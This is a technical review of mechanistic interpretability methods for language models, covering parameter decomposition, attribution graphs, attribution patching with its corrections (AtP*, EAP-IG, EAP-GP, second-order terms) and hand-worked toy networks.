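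The final decomposition split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important at each token position. A remainder term for each matrix makes up any difference between the subcomponents and the original weights, and the method always treats this term as unimportant.

The ablations act on weights, so they do not require a contrast prompt or an average activation as a replacement value. Removing a subcomponent still compares the model with one in which that piece of the weights is zero, but the partial masks also test partial removals.

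An eight-layer transformer predicts the importance values from all the hidden activations of the model being explained, including those at later token positions. Its layer sizes imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as that model has. The transformer's size will matter when the method is applied to larger models, which the researchers want to do.

Requiring complete robustness to the search would be unreasonable, because a network can contain more circuits than neurons, and circuits that are inactive on an input still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity, in equal numbers. Their contributions cancel, but a mask that removes only the negative ones leaves a total of 50, which could easily change the output. To avoid this, the researchers evaluate the decomposition with masks shared by all the inputs in a batch, so the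 optimiser has to find systematic faults and cannot adapt to the noise on one input.

Even so, the decomposition was only moderately robust. The table gives the KL divergence from the original model after searches of increasing length.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore cannot be removed safely. The paper does not settle how much robustness is enough, but suggests considering which ablations a researcher might realistically perform. Without an agreed standard, whether a part "cannot be removed" depends partly on how thoroughly one searches for harmful combinations.

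### Edges between important parts

Once the importance values have picked out the nodes, gradients score the edges. The activation of subcomponent $c$ is $a_c = V_c^{\top}\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the vector that enters its weight matrix. The score of an edge from source $c'$ to target $c$ is

$$A_{c' \to c} = \left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{\!*} a_{c'}\; g_{c'}.$$

The star means that the backward pass applies stop-gradients to every subcomponent except the source. The score is therefore gradient times activation for the direct effect alone, multiplied by the source's causal importance.

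The researchers want direct effects because they consider them the clearest evidence of what a subcomponent does in the model's algorithm. Suppose $c_1$ affects $c_3$ only through $c_2$. The ordinary derivative would add an edge from $c_1$ to $c_3$, and a reader could not tell whether it was a separate connection or the same chain counted again. With the stop-gradients, only the edges from $c_1$ to $c_2$ and from $c_2$ to $c_3$ remain.

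The factor $g_{c'}$ removes edges from sources that the model does not need. If a source has an activation of 4 and a derivative of 1, ordinary gradient times activation gives the edge a score of 4, but an importance of 0 reduces that score to 0. Without this factor, the graph would have many irrelevant edges, because subcomponents often respond to an input without affecting the answer. One drawback is that importance concerns the model's output, not the target of the edge. A source may strongly affect its target and still get an importance near zero because later layers suppress the effect. The scores of the edges into a target therefore need not add up to its activation.

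Unlike the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, these graphs do not freeze attention. Gradients pass through the softmax, so query and key subcomponents have edges to the attention output, and the graph can include part of the reason a head attends to a token. However, saturated attention makes some of these edges too small. To summarize many prompts, the researchers add up the edge scores. Because signed scores can cancel, they also have a variant that uses the absolute value of the target.

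### The princess and her crown

Given "The princess lost", the model continues with "her" with probability 0.586. Hundreds of subcomponents are important on most prompts, because the importance values are meant to preserve the whole output at every position. To isolate the subcomponents responsible for this prediction, the researchers optimised new importance values for the prompt. They kept the subcomponents fixed, rewarded a high probability for "her" after "lost", and penalised every subcomponent that stayed important.

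They did this in two ways. One used random and adversarial masks, as in training, but limited the adversary to subcomponents that were initially important on the prompt. The other used the importance values as masks, so everything outside the graph was off. Adversarial pruning left 150 subcomponents, and plain masking left six. The table shows the probability the model gave to "her" when run with each graph.

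| Treatment of subcomponents outside the graph | 150 subcomponents | Six subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Set to random strengths | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Set to adversarially chosen strengths | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The small graph has two paths. In one, two MLP subcomponents in the first layer respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer moves the information that the princess is female to the next position. The key and query subcomponents are active on almost every token, so the model seems to be using a general mechanism that attends to the previous token. The other path starts at "lost" and raises the probability of pronouns that can follow the verb. Both paths also appear in the large graph, where they contain the strongest positive edges to "her".

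Ordinary ablation confirms part of this account. Removing the attention output subcomponent at the end of the "princess" path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". For "The prince lost", plain masking again found six subcomponents. Running the princess prompt with only those six also produced "his", which suggests that the model predicts the male pronoun unless something overrides it.

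The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce "her" when nothing else is running. They fail under adversarial masks because they do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Node $y$ had this suppressing role in the earlier example. If we switch off both $x$ and $y$, nothing seems to be missing, but if $x$ stays on, the prediction depends on $y$. Pruning with random masks did not solve the problem either, since the resulting graph had 14 subcomponents and also fell below 0.0005.

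The comparison exaggerates the difference in two respects. The penalty on important subcomponents was about eleven times as heavy for the graph of six, so plain masking alone does not explain its small size. The researchers also optimised the larger graph against the same kind of adversary they used to evaluate it, so it was bound to have an advantage.

Their other main example provides more independent evidence. The model must close the bracket in `< u , v >` and gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Adversarial pruning left 158 subcomponents and plain masking left 14, with penalties that differed only by a factor of two. The researchers then removed the output subcomponents of the second of four attention layers (layer 1 in the paper, which counts from 0) at the position of "v". In the full model, the probability fell to 0.015. In the graph of 158 subcomponents, it fell to 0.021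 under adversarial masks but stayed at about 1.000 when everything outside the graph was turned off. The plain masking test therefore missed a dependence that ordinary ablation of the original model shows clearly.

The same example gives some support to the edge scores. Removing one of the two MLP subcomponents with the largest positive edges to the closing bracket lowered the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so these subcomponents seem to determine which kind of bracket it closes.

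A subcomponent can be indispensable without doing anything specific to the task. One in the last attention layer has strong edges to many later nodes, and removing it nearly destroys the prediction. The researchers think it mainly keeps activations at their usual size. The removal test finds whatever the model relies on, including such constant offsets, so a person still has to work out what each part does.

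### Graphs pruned without an adversary

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concludes that the problem probably affects any method that finds a circuit by masking without adversarial sampling, which would include much of the existing literature. Marks and colleagues, for example, measured faithfulness by setting everything outside a circuit to its average at once. A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour when the rest of the model is held at those values, but the rest may still contribute in normal operation.

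This is an argument by analogy, because the researchers did not run their adversary on circuits found by other methods. Those circuits often use different nodes and replace removed activations with average or contrast activations instead of zero, so they might be more or less fragile. The pronoun example also suggests that plain pruning can be a good way to find the strongest paths, though it would be a mistake to treat the six subcomponents as the whole computation.

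Another warning sign in the paper is that graphs pruned without an adversary often do better at the task than the model itself. This is weaker evidence, because the graph of 150 also raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 to 1.000 when the researchers switched off everything else. The pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" without requiring it to match the original, so both kinds of graph had a reason to overshoot. The researchers describe an alternative that would remove this incentive by comparing the full output distribution.

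Adversarial pruning does not give a complete account either. The drop from 0.586 to 0.443 means even the 150 subcomponents leave out something relevant. For the prince, the probability of "his" similarly fell from 0.512 to 0.383. The stricter graphs are also much harder to understand. The graph for a prediction that depends on three words in a four-layer model needs 150 nodes, and the researchers did not try to interpret all of them. No one has yet shown how large such graphs become in a model with dozens of layers.

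### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* criticizes its own results on the grounds that a graph could contain exactly the right nodes and still fail to explain the computation. A full explanation of a network should be an algorithm that someone could run in its place. An attribution graph records how strongly each source influenced each target on one input, but not the function that computes the target from the sources, so no one can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

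The targets $t = s_1 s_2$ and $t = 3s_1 + 2s_2 - 6$ both equal 6 at $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 3$. Their derivatives there are also the same, 3 with respect to $s_1$ and 2 with respect to $s_2$, so both graphs have two edges with a score of 6. The graphs are identical even though the first target requires both sources together and the second adds them up. If both sources double, the product rises to 24 and the linear function to 18.

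The argument does not apply equally to every edge. Apart from normalisation, the query, key and value matrices and the matrix leading into an MLP layer receive linear combinations of earlier subcomponent activations, so edges into them come close to describing the function itself. The difficulty arises at matrices after the attention pattern or the MLP neurons, where the source passes through a strong nonlinearity and the edge gives only its slope at one point.

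The paper's best reply is that a graph of influences is still useful for showing where information flows, and that the missing functions may be simpler than they could be. Strong interactions between subcomponents from unrelated circuits in the same MLP layer would cause errors, so training should discourage such interactions. A researcher might then only have to work out the functions within small groups of related subcomponents.

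To check this, the researchers estimated how strongly pairs of subcomponents interact in each MLP layer, based on whether they feed the same neurons and are important at the same time. In the first layer, most pairs interacted far less than a subcomponent interacts with itself. Many of the stronger interactions were between subcomponents in the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. The next layer had many more strong interactions, which the researchers say may mean that their decomposition of that layer is faulty. They call the measure crude, and it does not measure how much any interaction changes the model's output.

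## How wrong the gradient estimate is and how it is corrected

A gradient's accuracy in predicting the effect of a patch depends on how much the slope changes between the original and patched activations. The most harmful errors are near-zero scores for important nodes, because researchers then never patch those nodes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, looked for such errors in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and identified two common causes.

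### Saturation and cancellation

The first cause of error is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first has weight $\sigma(c)$, where $c$ is the first position's attention score minus the second's. On the clean prompt, $c = 6$ and the weight is 0.998. Patching the key at the first position lowers $c$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5. The slope of $\sigma$ at 6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −0.015, while the actual change is −0.498. The estimate of any effect that reaches the metric through this weight will be more than 30 times too small.

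The second cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total effect is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90% too low.

To repair the first failure, Kramár and colleagues work out the attention weights that a patch would really produce. They then multiply the change in these weights by the gradient of the metric with respect to them. For a query $q$ with attention weights $s$, the estimate is

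$$\hat{E}(q) = (s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial s}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

In the example, this formula uses the true change of −0.498, but it still approximates everything after the softmax linearly. The correction is simple for queries, because the patched weights come from combining one contrast query with the clean keys. A key affects the weights for the query at its own position and for every later query, so its score is a sum over those queries. Calculating this naively for every key takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, but Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square. The two corrections together need less computation than two forward passes.

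Their repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. When the dropped layer lies on the indirect route, the direct effect no longer has anything to cancel it. The final score averages the absolute values of the estimates,

$$\hat{c}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{E}_{\ell}(n)\big|,$$

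where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat{E}_{\ell}(n)$ is the estimate for node $n$ with layer $\ell$ dropped. Dividing by $L-1$ compensates for the pass that drops the node's own layer, which always gives zero. In a 12-layer model, the node from the example would get 0 in that pass, 10 in the pass that drops the layer on the indirect route, and 0.1 in the other ten. Its score is therefore 11/11 = 1. The agreement with the true effect is luck, since a 24-layer model would give 0.53, but either score is large enough to attract attention.

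GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs.

The evidence that cancellation causes the remaining misses is mixed. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues examined the three most important neurons that GradDrop had recovered. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among nodes with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain that miss, perhaps two indirect routes that cancel each other.

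### How well AtP* finds important nodes

Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find the nodes with the largest real effects and confirm them by patching. They compared attribution patching with several ways of using fewer real patches, such as patching random subsets of nodes, or patching fixed blocks of nodes and then searching within the most influential blocks. Attribution patching needed less computation than any of these, and AtP* improved on it by finding important nodes that attribution patching had ranked too low. For attention nodes on a prompt about a city and its country, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

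The misses were few, and they mattered much less when a method had to find only 90% of the top nodes. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the prompt pair was two unrelated passages of text, so it does not seem to depend on closely matched prompts. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompt pairs, because a cancellation on one pair often disappears on another. They recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For many pairs, they suggest using only the softmax repair for attention nodes and plain attribution patching for neurons.

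AtP* may still miss some nodes with large effects, and a large model has too many nodes to check each one. Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Kramár and colleagues set aside the highest-scoring nodes and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper bound on the largest effect that AtP* could have missed. The bound relies on the effects of different nodes roughly adding up, which is not true of redundant nodes.

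These tests measure only how well the estimates rank the nodes. The size of the error in each estimated effect also matters to anyone who wants to use the scores without patching.

### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for the inputs of neural networks in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with an average. To apply it inside a network, let the vector $a$ hold all the activations of one layer, let $b$ be a baseline for them, and let the target $t$ be a function of that layer. Move from $b$ to $a$ along the straight line $z(\alpha) = b + \alpha(a - b)$. By the chain rule, the target changes at the rate

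$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,t(z(\alpha)) = \sum_j (a_j - b_j)\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial z_j}.$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$t(a) - t(b) = \sum_j \underbrace{(a_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial t}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z(\alpha)} d\alpha}_{\text{score of source } j}.$$

The scores therefore add up to the whole change in the target, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points.

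The method corrects the estimates in both small examples from the introduction. For $m = a^2$ and $a = 3$, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, so the score is 9 instead of 18. For $m = \min(a, 1)$, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the score is 1 instead of 0. Both scores match the real effect of deletion, as they always do when only one activation changes.

When several activations change together, a node's score may differ from the effect of patching that node alone. Suppose both factors in the earlier output $ab$ go from 0 to 1 together. The slope with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages 0.5, so each factor gets a score of 0.5. For the redundant pair $a + b - ab$, the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - b$, which also averages 0.5. The scores are identical, even though setting either input back to 0 reduces the first output from 1 to 0 and leaves the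 second at 1.

### The axioms and their critics

The main theoretical argument for integrated gradients starts from conditions that any method of attribution should arguably meet:

- Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- The scores are complete.
- A source on which the target does not depend gets zero.
- The scores for a weighted sum of two targets are the same weighted sum of their separate scores.

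According to Friedman's 2004 result on cost sharing in economics, the only methods that qualify integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the actual value, or average such integrals over several paths. A path need not be straight, but no coordinate may reverse direction along it.

If we also require the scores to remain consistent when we rotate the coordinates, only the straight line is left. Suppose we rotate the coordinates so that one axis points from $b$ to $a$. The two points differ only along this axis, so it should get all the credit. On a straight line the other coordinates never change and get none, but a curved path can give them some. This condition is reasonable for the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. It is less compelling for neurons and learned features, because their axes are what a researcher wants to score.

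Critics doubt that completeness is worth having. In the two examples above, the fixed total forced the same scores on opposite situations, which supports their doubt. Critics also question why slopes near the baseline should count when the network may never operate there. Defenders answer that scores without a fixed total are not really attributions, because nothing determines their scale.

The axioms also do not specify the baseline. Zero is simple but may be an unusual activation, and the mean activation creates a mismatch between layers. If the input to a ReLU is −2 or 2 with equal probability, its mean is 0, which the ReLU maps to 0, but the mean output is 1. Scores for the input would then be based on the output's change from 0, while the next layer's baseline would be 1. Attribution patching avoids this choice by using the activation from a contrast prompt, though the researcher still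 has to choose the prompt.

### Integrated gradients for edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching. Their method, EAP-IG, runs the model on blends of the two prompts. Let $x_{\text{clean}}$ and $x_{\text{contrast}}$ be the token embeddings, and let $v_d$ be the input to the target node, as before. The score of an edge is

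$$\hat{E}(u \to d) = (u_{\text{contrast}} - u_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_d}\right|_{x_i}, \qquad x_i = x_{\text{contrast}} + \frac{i}{k}\,(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{contrast}}).$$

With $k = 1$, this is ordinary edge attribution patching. Hanna and colleagues use $k = 5$, which takes about five times as many gradient calculations, regardless of the number of edges. Marks and colleagues interpolate the outputs of the nodes instead, which takes longer in deeper models and performs about as well.

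EAP-IG does not inherit completeness from integrated gradients. A straight path between embeddings produces a curved path in the network's activations, but the formula multiplies the average slope by the whole difference in $u$, as if $u$ had moved in a straight line at constant speed. The steering method for Gemma3-27B avoids this error by keeping each activation's rate of change inside the integral.

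Blending also makes KL divergence usable as a metric. The gradient of KL divergence is zero at the clean prompt, but only the last of the five points is that prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that all these variants still require a contrast prompt that aligns with the clean one.

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, replacing all activations outside the circuit with contrast activations. EAP-IG's improvement over ordinary edge attribution patching varied widely between tasks. For subject–verb agreement, the ordinary method gave completely unfaithful circuits below 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG included. EAP-IG raised faithfulness by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country, but by only about 0.1 for small circuits that complete a date range. On the indirect-object task,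 faithfulness levelled off at about 0.6 with both methods, while circuits based on real patches quickly passed 0.8.

These gains seem to come from EAP-IG's better ranking of the most important edges, which largely determine whether a small circuit works. Among roughly the top 50 edges, its ranking had more in common with the real one than the ordinary method's did. Its estimates of patch effects had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the real effects on every task, always higher than the ordinary method's, but their total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the real one than the ordinary method's did.

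### Changing the path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a straight path wastes some of its steps. For one edge in the indirect-object task, they found that the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path. They instead choose the path by gradient descent, starting from the clean activation. Each step moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output with the contrast activation. They then average the gradients at the points visited.

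The table compares the methods on GPT-2 Small, with 97.5% of edges left out of the circuit.

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, date range | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

Flat stretches of the path do not convincingly explain the substantial gain on the indirect-object task. The metric does not change on a flat stretch, so that stretch correctly contributes nothing to the average slope. For example, if the metric rises by 1 over the middle 60% of the path and is flat elsewhere, the slope is 1.67 in the middle and averages 1 over the whole path, which equals the total change. Sampling only the steep part would overestimate the change as 1.67.

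EAP-GP also multiplies its average slope by the whole activation difference, even though its path is curved, and its update rule does not guarantee that the path ends at the contrast activation. The scores may therefore rank edges well without measuring the size of their effects. Taking more than five steps sometimes lowered faithfulness, whereas adding steps should not usually make an integral estimate less accurate.

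### The second-order error

A Taylor expansion can also be extended by one term to show what the gradient leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, take this approach. If a patch changes a node's activation from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and $g$ is the gradient at $a$, then

$$m(a + \delta) - m(a) = \underbrace{g \cdot \delta}_{\text{estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)}_{\text{error}}.$$

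The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. If the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ per unit of distance along the patch, the remainder $\Phi$ is at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$.

For $m = a^2$, deleting $a$ means changing it from 3 to 0, so $\delta = -3$. The gradient estimate of the change in $m$ is −18. The Hessian is 2, so the quadratic term is 9, and adding it to the estimate gives the true effect, −9.

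The reliability score compares the quadratic term with the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}.$$

In the example, $\tilde{R}$ is 9/18 = 0.5. $\tilde{R}$ approximates the size of the error relative to the estimate, so a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. Because of the remainder, $\tilde{R}$ can differ from the actual relative error by at most $L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3 / (6\,|g\cdot\delta|)$.

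Calculating the whole Hessian would be impractical, but the formula needs only its product with $\delta$. One backward pass gives $g$. A second backward pass differentiates the number $g \cdot \delta$, with $\delta$ held constant, to give $H\delta$. The whole calculation takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. On Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured a running time 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

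The correction works only if the patch is fairly small. In the saturated attention example, the quadratic term changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, which is still far from the exact change of −0.498 found by recomputing the softmax. The reliability score of about 3 does correctly show that the original estimate is useless. For larger patches, Zhang and Wang divide the path into $K$ steps and correct each one, which lowers the bound on the remainder by a factor of $K^2$.

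### Results on five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the median attention head, attribution patching was already accurate to within 4–7%, and one correction reduced its error by 72–90%. For the inputs to MLP neurons, the median error was around 35%, and one correction reduced it by 56–67%.

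Errors were much larger for the heads with the largest real effects. The table gives the average error for the top five, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The last column is for integrated gradients computed by moving one head at a time. A dash means that Zhang and Wang considered the calculation too computationally demanding.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
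|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

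On the indirect-object task, five steps removed most of the error in three of the four models. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. One head in GPT-2 Small has a real effect of 0.765, the seventh largest, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The correction helped but still underestimated the effect, at 0.404, and ranked the head 12th.

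The results for factual recall are harder to explain. Integrated gradients along a single head's path should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but the error was still 64% after ten steps. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. More steps would normally reduce an error caused by curvature alone. The estimates and the real patches may have measured slightly different quantities, or the metric may change very abruptly along these paths. Either way, the second-order term is not the main source of error in these cases.

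The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning signal. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

### Local and downstream curvature

Zhang and Wang's central claim is that most of the error comes from the network downstream of a node, not from the nonlinearity at the node itself. For MLP neurons in three model families, the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function. The two curvatures were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$), and a correction based only on local curvature produced errors above 750%.

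This comparison does not separate the two sources. Let $z$ be a neuron's input and $h = f(z)$ its output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial z^2} = f''(z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} + f'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial h^2}.$$

The first term is the local contribution and the second is the downstream contribution. Zhang and Wang compare the left-hand side with $f''(z)$ alone, leaving out the factor $\partial m/\partial h$, which differs from neuron to neuron. This omission could have caused both the low correlation and the failed correction.

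Their own measurements suggest that the local part of the error is large for neurons. Patching a neuron's input has the same real effect as patching its output, and the rest of the network is identical in both cases. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs, so most of the error for inputs must come from the neuron's activation function. Kramár and colleagues scored neuron outputs for this reason. For attention heads, which Zhang and Wang scored after the softmax, the claim is true almost by definition, since a head's output enters the residual stream linearly.

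AtP* recomputes the softmax to deal with the nonlinearity immediately after a query or key. This step uses the exact change in the attention weights and no curvature. AtP* also includes GradDrop, which deals with interactions between routes through the whole network. Their description of AtP* as a fix that uses only local curvature is therefore at most half right.

Zhang and Wang's version of AtP* seems to differ from the original. They describe it as linearising the softmax and say it needs the same amount of computation as attribution patching, but the original's GradDrop step alone needs up to 24 extra backward passes in Pythia-410M. In their tests on that model, the error for attention heads was 4.4% with attribution patching, 2.9% with their AtP* and 1.0% with the second-order correction. These results are weak evidence against the original method, because Kramár and colleagues designed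 it to rank nodes and its softmax correction applies to queries and keys rather than head outputs. Zhang and Wang acknowledge a similar difference in aims for GIM, which did worse than plain attribution patching on most of their tasks.

### What the correction costs

For a single node, the correction takes more computation than a real patch, so it only saves computation if it covers many nodes at once. Zhang and Wang say that one Hessian-vector product covers all the nodes together.

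But a joint Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ includes interactions between nodes. For the output $ab$ with both factors equal to 1, deleting $a$ alone changes the output by −1. The gradient predicts this exactly, and the correction is zero because the second derivative with respect to $a$ alone is zero. If $\delta$ includes the deletion of both factors, however, the entry of $H\delta$ for $a$ is −1, and the corrected estimate for $a$ becomes −0.5. Integrated gradients gives $a$ the same share when both factors move together. The paper's error bounds apply to the version that treats each node separately.

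The proposed workflow calculates $\tilde{R}$ for every node and corrects only the nodes with high scores. In one test on GPT-2 Small, this captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But $\tilde{R}$ already contains $\delta^{\top}H\delta$, so calculating the score also gives the correction. It might be better to use the score to choose which nodes to patch for real. Zhang and Wang also mention a follow-up method, Guided-AP, which uses a few real patches to learn the systematic errors of attribution patching and correct the other estimates.

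### Features with kinks and jumps

The second-order analysis assumes that the metric is smooth along the patch. This holds for softmax, GELU and SiLU, and for normalisation unless the denominator approaches zero. It does not hold for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero on both sides of its kink. Suppose a patch changes the input of a ReLU feature from 1 to −2. The feature's activation changes by −1, but the gradient estimate is −3. Because the Hessian is zero, the correction leaves the estimate unchanged and the reliability score is 0, which wrongly indicates that the estimate is perfectly reliable.

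Using several steps reduces the error from a kink, because only the step that crosses the kink has the wrong slope. The error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K$ instead of $1/K^2$. Extra steps do not help with a jump, because the slopes leave it out. For example, when the input to a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 1.5 falls from 3 to 0, the activation also falls from 3 to 0, but the slopes account for only half of that fall. The other half is the drop from 1.5 to 0 at the threshold. Integrated gradients has the same error, however many steps it takes. So do top-k features, where a model keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero, whenever a patch changes which features the model keeps.

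Zhang and Wang leave the effect of ReLU and top-k encoders to future work, but they report one test on JumpReLU features in GPT-2 Small. The correction reduced the average error, which was already small, by 81–86%. They patched the features' activations, which the decoder turns linearly into a change in the residual stream. JumpReLU's jump is in the encoder, before the patched activations, so the patch doesn't cross it, and GPT-2's own layers are smooth. The harder case is a graph in which one feature influences another through the second feature's encoder, as in the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues.

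## One small network scored under each convention

Attribution scores can disagree because of estimation errors or because they measure different things. Disagreements of the second kind remain even when every score is exact. We can tell these cases apart using two networks small enough to work out by hand.

### A source with two routes to the output

The first network has a source $s$, a middle node $h$ and an output $y$:

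$$h = \text{ReLU}(s - 1), \qquad y = 3h - s.$$

The source $s$ lowers $y$ directly. When $s$ exceeds the threshold of 1, it also raises $y$ through $h$. The clean input has $s = 2$, which gives $h = 1$ and $y = 1$. The contrast input has $s = 0$, which gives $h = 0$ and $y = 0$, so the swap changes $y$ by 1. The table also includes two other contrast values and measures every change from contrast to clean.

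| Score of $s$ | Contrast $s = 0$ | Contrast $s = 1.5$ | Contrast $s = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real change in $y$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient at the clean point | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient at the contrast point | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Direct effect only | −2 | −0.5 | −3 |

With the contrast at $s = 0$, the clean and contrast inputs differ by 2. At the clean point $h$ is active, so the slope is $3 - 1 = 2$ and the estimate is 4. At the contrast point $h$ is inactive, so the slope is −1 and the estimate is −2. Integrated gradients average the slope along the path, which is −1 over the first half and 2 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 1. As with any ReLU, a second-order correction leaves both gradient estimates unchanged.

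The direct effect is −2 because $y$ falls by 2 when we hold $h$ at 1 and raise $s$ from 0 to 2. The gradient at the contrast point has the same value only because the route through $h$ is closed there. With a contrast of 1.5, the route is open at both endpoints, so the two scores differ.

Gradients can be trusted when both inputs are above the threshold. There, the whole network reduces to a straight line, $y = 3(s-1) - s = 2s - 3$, so the slope at any point predicts the change exactly. The metric's value doesn't indicate whether this condition holds. It is 0 on both contrast inputs, but the clean gradient's prediction is exact for one and four times too large for the other.

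*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result of this kind for graph neural networks, which pass information along the edges of an input graph. If such a network has no activation functions or biases, the gradient for an edge in one layer equals the change in the output from removing that edge from that layer. Removing several edges from the same layer changes the output by the sum of their gradients.

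The restriction to one layer matters even though the network is linear. Suppose a signal of 1 crosses the same edge, with weight $w = 1$, in two successive layers, so that the output is $w^2$. The gradient with respect to $w$ is 2, but removing the edge from both layers lowers the output by only 1. Scoring each layer's copy separately gives 1 and 1, which is right for removing either copy alone, but their sum overstates the effect of removing both. ReLUs add a further problem, which He and colleagues acknowledge. Removing an edge can switch neurons on or off, and edges into an inactive neuron score zero regardless of the effect they might have on an active path.

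### Direct or total effect

With a contrast of −1, swapping $s$ does not change $y$. The swap raises $h$ from 0 to 1, which adds 3 to $y$, but the direct path from $s$ to $y$ subtracts 3. A graph would still show strong edges from $s$ to $h$ and from $h$ to $y$.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to illustrate that dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a chain of strong edges in a network doesn't establish that its first node affects the output.

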